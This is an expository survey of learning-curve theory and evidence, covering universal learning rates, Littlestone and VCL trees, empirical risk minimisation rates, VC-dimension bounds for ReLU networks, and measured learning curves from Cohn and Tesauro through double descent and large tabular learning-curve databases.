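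A class with an infinite Littlestone tree cannot be learned at a rate faster than 1/m. Choose a random path down the tree, give its points the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and label each point by the direction the path takes there. The test point lies deeper than every training point with probability about 0.72/(m + 1). When it does, the training set gives no information about its label, so every learner is wrong half the time. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) uses this construction to prove that for every learner there is a single path on which the expected error is at least 1/(33m) for infinitely many m.

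A class requires arbitrarily slow rates exactly when it has an infinite VC-Littlestone (VCL) tree. In this tree, an adversary shows one point in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and may label them in any combination. The class must therefore shatter larger and larger sets, whatever labels the adversary has already announced. Infinite d is a weaker property, because the large shattered sets may disappear once the learner has seen a few labels.

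Bousquet and colleagues describe a class of infinite VC dimension that can be learned at an exponential rate. The inputs come in groups of one point, two points, three points and so on. Each rule gives label 1 to some of the points in a single group and label 0 to everything else. The class shatters every group, so its VC dimension is infinite. But one example with label 1 identifies the group, which leaves only finitely many rules. A learner that predicts 1 only for inputs it has seen with label 1 therefore has an exponential rate. If the distribution is uniform over a group of k points, half of which have label 1, the learner's expected error after m examples is (1/2)(1 − 1/k)^m. After 5,000 examples this is 0.003 for k = 1,000 but 0.4975 for k = 1,000,000. The error falls exponentially for every k, but the worst case over all k is 1/2 for every m.

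| Class | d | Best rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | 1 | exponential |
| Subsets of a single group | infinite | exponential |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | 1/m |
| Thresholds on the real line, together with subsets of a single group | infinite | 1/m |
| All rules on the whole numbers | infinite | arbitrarily slow |

A finite d rules out arbitrarily slow rates, but otherwise d does not determine the rate. The type of input can matter more. Linear classifiers on real inputs have a rate of 1/m, but if the inputs are whole numbers and all the weights are positive, the rate is exponential.

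The learners that achieve these rates in general are not ERMs. If the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, the learner has a strategy for the game that makes only finitely many mistakes. It can't tell from random examples when it has made its last mistake, so it runs the strategy on separate batches of data and combines the results. If there is an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, a similar strategy eventually rules out at least one labelling of every set of k points, for some k. From then on the problem resembles one with a VC dimension of k − 1, and the learner can use the one-inclusion predictor.

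The rates describe how the error falls as the number of examples goes to infinity, so they don't determine where it starts to fall. The class of parity functions on 100 bits is finite, so its rate is exponential, but with uniform inputs the error stays close to 1/2 until there are almost 100 examples.

### Antos and Lugosi's question

The hard distribution behind the classic lower bound of order d/m also changes with m. In 1996 András Antos and Gábor Lugosi asked what lower bound holds if the distribution must stay fixed as m grows. They looked for the largest d′ such that, for every learner, some fixed realizable distribution keeps the expected error at d′/m or more for infinitely many m. They found d′ for some classes, including linear classifiers, where it is of the order of the number of dimensions. They also showed that in general neither d nor the growth in the number of labellings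 determines d′.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*, answered the question for all classes of finite d. They use trees in which the adversary shows the same number of points, k, in every round. The VCL dimension is the largest k for which the class has an infinite tree of this kind. It is zero if there is no infinite Littlestone tree, and it never exceeds d. If its value is v, some learner has an expected error of at most

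8v/m + C·e^(−cm)

on every realizable distribution, where only C and c depend on the distribution. Conversely, for every learner some distribution keeps the error at v/(100m) or more for infinitely many m. The two constants differ by a factor of 800, so the theorem gives the order of the error and not its precise size.

The VCL dimension can be far smaller than d. For example, a class whose rules label 1,000 isolated points in any way and cut the real line at a threshold has d = 1,001, because it shatters the 1,000 points together with one point on the line. Its VCL dimension is only 1, because each path of an infinite tree runs out of isolated points and thresholds can't shatter two points on the line. The classic lower bound implies that some distribution forces an error of about 0.018 at m = 10,000. But on each fixed distribution the error eventually falls below about 8/m, which is 0.0008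 at that sample size.

The exponential term eventually fades, but that may take ten examples or ten billion, depending on the distribution, and the number can't be predicted from the class. This makes it hard to plan how much data to collect. Bousquet and colleagues write that their results don't describe the curve at any finite sample size. They do show that unlabelled data can't improve the 1/m term by more than a constant factor. The hard distribution of inputs depends only on the class, so the limit holds even for a learner that knows this distribution in advance.

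### Where the VC dimension returns

The textbook sentence covers every ERM, whereas these rates are for the best possible learner. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, worked out the rate of the worst ERM for each class, and for that rate, whether d is finite matters again.

For thresholds on the whole numbers, suppose every label is 1 and the input k has probability 2^(−k). No rule in the class labels every number 1, so an ERM must choose a finite cut-off. If it chooses the lowest cut-off that fits its examples, it errs whenever the new input is larger than all of them, which again has probability about 0.72/(m + 1). The learner that predicts 1 until it sees a 0 makes no errors here, but it isn't an ERM because the rule it uses is outside the class.

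Some classes of finite d have a slightly slower rate, (log m)/m. One example is the class of rules that give label 1 to exactly one whole number. Suppose 1,000 numbers are equally likely and all have label 0. An ERM can keep giving label 1 to a number that is not in the sample, so its error stays at 0.001 until the sample contains all 1,000. That takes about 7,500 examples on average, and when m is 7,500, an error of 0.001 is 7.5 times 1/m. A distribution that repeats this pattern with ever larger and rarer groups of numbers keeps the error on the order of (log m)/m for infinitely many m.

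If d is infinite, the worst ERM is arbitrarily slow or worse, even when another learner has an exponential rate. Suppose the points come in groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each rule must give label 1 to at least half of the points in one group. Every true label is 0, and a group of 1,048,576 points has total probability 0.1. After five million examples, about 500,000 have come from this group, so more than half of its points are still unseen. An ERM may give label 1 to all the unseen points, which makes its error about 0.06.

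Hanneke and Xu also describe an ERM that never learns. Its class contains every rule that gives label 1 to only a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1, and the rule that gives label 1 to every number in that range. The inputs are uniform and every label is 1, so the class contains a perfect rule. The ERM gives label 1 to its training inputs and to nothing else. It makes no training errors, but its true error is 1 at every sample size. The nearest-neighbour rule, which also has infinite d and no training errors, would be right about every input after one example.

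### When no rule is perfect

If the class contains no perfect rule, we follow the estimation error, which this literature calls the excess error. Here the guarantee over all distributions is of order √(d/m), much weaker than d/m. Learning can again be far easier under a fixed distribution. Suppose the class has only two rules, one right 55% of the time and the other always predicting the opposite. An ERM picks the worse one for about 16% of training sets of size 100 but fewer than 0.1% of those of size 1,000.

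Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, show that the worst ERM's excess error falls exponentially if the class is finite, falls faster than 1/√m if the class is infinite but d is finite, and can fall arbitrarily slowly if d is infinite. The best possible learner does better on some classes. According to Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, its excess error on an infinite class falls nearly exponentially if the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, falls slightly faster than 1/√m if the class has one but no infinite VCL tree, and can fall arbitrarily slowly otherwise. The same trees determine which rate applies whether or not there is a perfect rule.

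A learner that is best on each fixed distribution is not always best in the worst case. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, study this conflict for squared loss instead of classification error. With M candidate functions, an ERM reaches the exponential rate, but its worst-case excess loss is of order √((log M)/m), while the best learners achieve (log M)/m by averaging several functions. One averaging method achieves both rates for finite classes. For countably infinite classes, they prove that no method can fully achieve both.

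A learner often knows more about the inputs than about the labels. *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gives the example of an email provider that has a large archive of messages but will choose the task, such as detecting spam or phishing, later. The paper lets the constants depend on the distribution of the inputs but not on how the labels arise. The best rate is 1/√m if d is finite and arbitrarily slow if d is infinite, as in the theory for all distributions at once.

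The hard problems for the √(d/m) bound all use the same inputs, d equally likely shattered points, and only the label probabilities change with m. Even with two rules and a single possible input, the label may be 1 with probability slightly above or slightly below 1/2. A learner needs about 1/ε² examples to detect a bias of ε, so with m examples it can't reliably detect a bias of about 1/√m, and its excess error is of that order.

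The rate improves if the learner only has to come within, say, 10% of the best rule's error. It is then exponential for finite classes and 1/m for infinite classes with finite d, but it remains arbitrarily slow if d is infinite.

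## Trained neural networks: what measured curves show

A neural network of fixed design usually has a finite VC dimension d, so the previous section's theory of infinite d does not apply. The textbook claim is still difficult to test on a network, because nobody knows d exactly for most networks and gradient descent doesn't always find the weights that make the fewest training mistakes.

### How large d is

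*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) studies networks whose units apply a piecewise linear function. The usual choice is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For a network with W weights in L layers, the VC dimension d is at most of order WL log W, and some networks of each size reach order WL log(W/L). Depth therefore raises d. But if the units output only 0 or 1, d is at most of order W log W at any depth.

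A network can shatter more points than it has weights by storing many labels in a single weight. A number with 1,000 binary digits can hold the labels of 1,000 points. In the construction Bartlett and colleagues use, the first layer picks one of 1,000 such numbers and the later layers read off one digit. This network shatters a million points with 33,002 weights, but it needs 5,003 layers and weights accurate to 1,000 binary digits, and gradient descent is unlikely to find anything like it.

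For a particular ReLU network, their theorem gives an upper limit that one can calculate:

d ≤ L + (W₁ + … + W_L) · log₂(4eR · log₂(2eR)),

where Wᵢ is the number of weights in the first i layers, and R adds up the units after multiplying the number in each layer by the layer's position. Weights near the input count several times in the sum, so they can raise d more than weights near the output.

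A small network with 50 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs and one output has 5,201 weights, and the formula gives an upper limit of about 137,000 on its VC dimension. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) uses a construction by Eric Baum to show that a network with n inputs and an even number k of hidden threshold units shatters any kn points in general position. Two ReLUs can act as one threshold unit on a finite set of points, so the 100 ReLUs can replace 50 threshold units, and the small network shatters at least 50 × 50 = 2,500 points. Even for a network this small, the upper limit is about 55 times the lower one.

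A larger network that takes 32 × 32 colour images (3,072 numbers) and has ten hidden layers of 4,096 ReLUs would have 164 million weights, and the formula puts d below 27 billion. The limit is tighter if each weight is a 32-bit number, because the network can then compute at most 2^(32W) different rules, so d is at most 32W, or 5.2 billion. The same construction as before shows that d is at least 6.3 million.

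CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images of this size, has 50,000 training images, so the lower limit is 126 times the size of the training set. Fully connected networks classify these images far better than chance, but such a network would learn nothing from CIFAR-10 if the curve stayed flat up to d.

### Early experiments

Around 1990, researchers hoped to use d to predict how many examples a network needed. Baum and Haussler proved that, with W weights and N threshold units, (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε) examples are enough for an error of at most ε with high confidence, if the network gets all but a fraction ε/2 of them right. They considered the constant 32 far too large and suggested that about W/ε examples might be enough. For an error of 10%, that is ten examples per weight, a rule of thumb that the engineer Bernard Widrow had already proposed. At that error, for a network with 26 inputs, three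 hidden units and one output, which has 85 weights, the theorem gives about 195,000 examples and the rule of thumb gives 850.

In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* (1990), Cohn and Tesauro measured average learning curves for four simple targets and compared them with the theory. Two targets were linear, one testing whether more than half of 50 binary inputs are 1 and the other whether 50 inputs between 0 and 1 add up to more than 25. The other two used 25 inputs, binary in one and between 0 and 1 in the other, plus a binary input that reverses the label when it equals 1. Those two need hidden units, and for them Cohn and Tesauro used the network with 85 weights.

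They trained 20 networks at each sample size from 40 to 500 for the linear targets, and 40 networks at each size from 40 to 1,000 for the others. They started each network from random weights, trained it on new random examples and tested it on 2,048 more. Training continued until the network classified every training example correctly by a set margin, and they discarded any run that needed more than 50,000 passes through the data.

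The shape of the curve depended on the type of input. With real-valued inputs, the error fell like 1/m for both kinds of target. For the linear target, the squared correlation with the suitably transformed data was 0.996 for a 1/m law and 0.943 for an exponential law. With binary inputs, the exponential law fitted better, though the goodness-of-fit check was inconclusive for the target with a reversing input. All the curves lay below the theoretical bounds. For real-valued inputs, they were within a small constant factor of the one-inclusion bound d/(m + 1), even though that bound holds for the worst-case distribution.

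With binary inputs the class is finite, so the learning curve must eventually fall exponentially. The open question was why the exponential decline came so early. Physicists had suggested a gap, meaning that no rule in the class has an error between zero and some positive level, so a learner whose error falls below that level must have found the target. Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, reported no evidence of such a gap. For the majority target there is at most a tiny gap, because some linear classifiers disagree with it on only one of the 2^50 inputs.

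These experiments give little evidence of where the decline starts. For the linear targets d is about 50, and only the smallest sample size, 40, lies below that. The curves for the other two targets changed shape visibly at about 200 examples, and Cohn and Tesauro fitted their laws only from there on. The discarded runs made up 3.8% and 7.7% of the runs for the linear targets, and 13% and 6% for the others. Dropping them leaves only networks that fit their training data perfectly, as the theorems require, but a practitioner whose training fails cannot do the same.

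Martin and Pittman (1989), in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, trained networks on digits from bank checks and on letters that people wrote with a stylus. When the networks had plenty of data and were large enough to fit it, their error was typically 4% to 5%, and the number of connections had little effect on it. Martin and Pittman concluded that theories which predict generalisation from capacity might not be relevant to networks trained by backpropagation. However, they measured capacity by counting connections, which is only a rough guide to d for networks of that kind.

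### A worst case that starts early

Gradient descent may cause the early decline in these experiments by choosing good rules among those that fit the training set. Kowalczyk and Ferra removed that explanation in *MLP can provably generalise much better than VC-bounds indicate* by calculating the error of the worst rule that fits. Their networks have threshold units in the first hidden layer, and the inputs lie very close to a curved line in the input space.

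With n inputs, the boundary of one hidden unit can cross a suitable curve n times. If the first layer has w weights, the network's label can therefore change up to w times along the curve. Suppose the true label is the same everywhere. A rule that fits the data can still be wrong in the gaps between neighbouring examples, and each wrong gap uses up two label changes, one at each end. The worst rule spends its w/2 gaps on the longest ones. With α = m/w examples per first-layer weight, its expected error in a very large network is

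(1 + ln 2α) / (2α)

for α above 1/2, and 1 for smaller α, since there are then enough label changes for every gap. The error is 0.85 at α = 1, 0.33 at α = 5 and 0.20 at α = 10.

So the worst ERM does have a flat stretch, which ends at half the number of first-layer weights. But the VC dimension d of these networks grows like w times the logarithm of the number of hidden units, so the decline starts at an ever smaller fraction of d as the network gets wider. The usual VC bound stays at 1 however large α is, because it allows for the largest set that the network shatters, and typical inputs near this curve are much harder to shatter. Using a count for typical inputs instead helps only a little. The bound then first drops below 1 at α = 6.2, where the true worst-case error is already 0.28.

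### Measuring an effective VC dimension

In *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*, Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994) proposed estimating the VC dimension by experiment. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011) describe the procedure in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*.

1. Choose a number n and generate 2n labelled examples.
2. Split them into two halves and reverse every label in the second half.
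3. Train the classifier on all 2n examples together.
4. Restore the original labels and record the difference between the classifier's error rates on the two halves.
5. Repeat this many times, average the differences, and do the same for other values of n.
6. Find the number h for which a theoretical formula comes closest to these averages. This h is the estimate of d.

Reversing the labels makes the difference as large as possible, because a classifier that fits the reversed labels is wrong about the original ones. If E is the training error on the 2n examples in step 3, the difference is exactly 1 − 2E. Random labels are still random after half of them are reversed, so in that case the procedure measures how well the classifier can fit random labels.

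Writing τ for n/h, the formula is

0.16 · (ln 2τ + 1)/(τ − 0.149) · (√(1 + 1.2(τ − 0.149)/(ln 2τ + 1)) + 1)

for τ above 1/2, and 1 for smaller τ. It is therefore flat until n = h/2. Both halves together then contain exactly h examples, so the formula has the start of the decline at d built into it. Vapnik and colleagues set the constants 0.16 and 1.2 numerically, and the value 0.149 makes the falling part begin at 1.

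One can check the formula for linear classifiers. When a classifier with a large number N of inputs is trained by least squares on random labels, its training error follows from the geometry of the fit, and the difference in error between the halves is 2Φ(√(r/(1 − r))) − 1, where r = N/(2n) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table compares this with the formula for h = N.

| Examples in each half (n/N) | Formula | Least squares on random labels |
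|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The agreement is good, but it depends on the training method. By Cover's count, linear classifiers can typically fit random labels on up to 2N points. With exact ERM, the difference would therefore be about 1 at n = N, where the formula gives 0.72. Matching that difference would require an h of at least 2N, twice the true VC dimension. The procedure measures what a training method can fit on typical inputs, whereas d describes what the class can fit on the most favourable ones.

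McDonald and colleagues report that the method recovered the known d when Vapnik and colleagues tried it on linear classifiers, and they offer a proof that the estimate concentrates around the true value. Mpoudeu (2017), in *Use Of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension in Model Selection*, argues that one step in the proof does not follow and that the theorem is false as stated, although he expects some version of it to hold. He also questions the derivation of the formula, because it conditions on an event whose probability tends to zero, and he found the procedure unstable in his own simulations. *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design* warns that random variation between samples can make the estimate inaccurate.

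Large networks are also harder to measure this way. As long as the network can memorise all 2n random labels, the difference stays at 1, which shows only that h is at least 2n. The experimenter might have to train the ten-layer network above on millions of random labels before the difference fell below 1.

An estimate obtained this way isn't evidence that learning curves turn at d. The procedure never measures error on new examples with true labels, and the turn at h comes from the curve the experimenter assumed.

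### Random guessing, power laws and peaks

Joel Hestness and colleagues measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in a 2017 paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They describe an idealised curve with three parts. With very little data, the network does no better than guessing. Then the error falls as a power of the training-set size, and finally it levels off at a value that more data can't reduce.

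The first part is weak evidence for a link with d, even though it looks like the textbook's flat stretch. Hestness and colleagues looked for the best network at each sample size, so different points on a curve can belong to networks with different VC dimensions. They saw the guessing region in image classification with 1,000 categories, when there were only a few images per category. That suggests a limit set by the number of examples per category, and such a limit would be the same for small and large networks. The VC dimension is also defined only for two labels, so it isn't clear which number to compare with a curve for 1,000 categories.

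Deep networks can also have a peak like the one for least squares, near the point where the network can only just fit its data. Spigler and colleagues found it in 2018. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found it in standard image and translation networks and showed that, because of it, adding data can make a network perform worse. Some of their translation networks did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the larger set was close to the most that the network could fit.

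Nakkiran and colleagues define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. This quantity resembles the h of the 1994 procedure, but it uses the actual labels of the task. It rises if training lasts longer and falls if many labels are wrong, and neither changes d. The peak was most pronounced with wrong labels. Its position therefore depends on the network, the training and the data together, and can't be determined from the network's design alone.

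### Thousands of curves on real data

The evidence on deep networks comes from a few tasks, with few sample sizes per curve. Yan and colleagues collected curves for 28 learners on 265 tabular data sets. Their training sets start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% at a time, so the curves are sampled four times as densely as in the first version of the database. An analysis of that version had concluded that the large majority of curves are well-behaved, but it compared only neighbouring sample sizes. Yan and colleagues compare every pair of sizes on a curve.

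On the 72 curated data sets, without rescaling the features, 11.1% of the curves were non-monotone, meaning that the error rose significantly somewhere. Adding curves that fell too unevenly to be convex brings the total to 14.3%, compared with 8.1% in the older database under the same tests. Differences between learners are much larger. The next table gives the share of non-monotone curves for some of them. Standardising means rescaling each feature to mean 0 and variance 1.

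| Learner | Original features | Standardised features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 4.2% | 0% |
| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 18.1% | 2.8% |
| Ridge classifier | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 18.1% | 26.4% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 43.1% | 44.4% |

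Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis both choose from the linear classifiers, so they have the same VC dimension on any two-label data set. Yet logistic regression's learning curves have no significant rises on the 72 data sets, while the discriminant's have them on almost half. The discriminant's rises are mostly peaks, which occur when the number of examples is close to the number of features, as the theory for least squares predicts. Yan and colleagues probably missed some peaks, because about 15% of the curated data sets have fewer than 16 features, so any peak would come before the first measurement.

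The neural networks' learning curves peaked for a different reason. The peaks came at the same few sample sizes on many unrelated data sets, and Yan and colleagues traced them to the batches that gradient descent uses. If the training set doesn't divide evenly, the last batch can be tiny, and the update from it can disturb the training. With batches of 200, for example, a training set of 1,001 leaves a single example for the last batch. Standardising the features removed these peaks. Some networks also showed sudden drops in error, which Yan and colleagues picked out by eye, and rescaling the features removed those too.

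A peak or sudden drop in a network's learning curve can thus come from the software, though someone who saw only one such curve might attribute it to the network's capacity. An experimenter can check the cause by changing the batch size and feature scaling, which leave d unchanged.

Irregular curves also make it harder to plan data collection. When Yan and colleagues fitted a power law to the curves, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for non-monotone curves as for monotone ones. Curves that cross each other make it harder to choose a learner from small samples. A common way to save time is to train several learners on little data, drop the worst and train the rest on more. This nearly always found the best or second-best learner when the curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when they crossed frequently.

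The database is good evidence on whether curves keep falling, the textbook's third claim, but weak evidence on the other two. A curve that starts at 16 examples can't show a flat stretch that ends before that, and for most of the learners, nobody has calculated d.

### Testing a network without knowing d

An experiment can show that a network's error starts to fall before the number of examples reaches its VC dimension d, even if d isn't known exactly. Suppose a network can be trained to fit the same 10,000 inputs perfectly under each of ten random two-way labellings. If it could produce fewer than half of all possible labellings, the probability of ten successes would be below 0.1%. If it can produce at least half, the Sauer–Shelah lemma implies that d is at least 5,000. If the same network then has an error clearly below 1/2 after training on 500 examples with true labels, its error started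 to fall at d/10 examples or earlier.

This test does not require exact empirical risk minimisation, because a perfect fit proves that suitable weights exist, however training found them. A failure to fit is inconclusive, since gradient descent may not have found weights that would work.

Showing that a decline starts after d is much harder because it requires an upper bound on d. For the small network with 5,201 weights, the curve would have to stay at chance beyond 137,000 examples. Even then, the training might cause the delay, as it does for networks that learn parity functions only after many more examples than exhaustive search needs.
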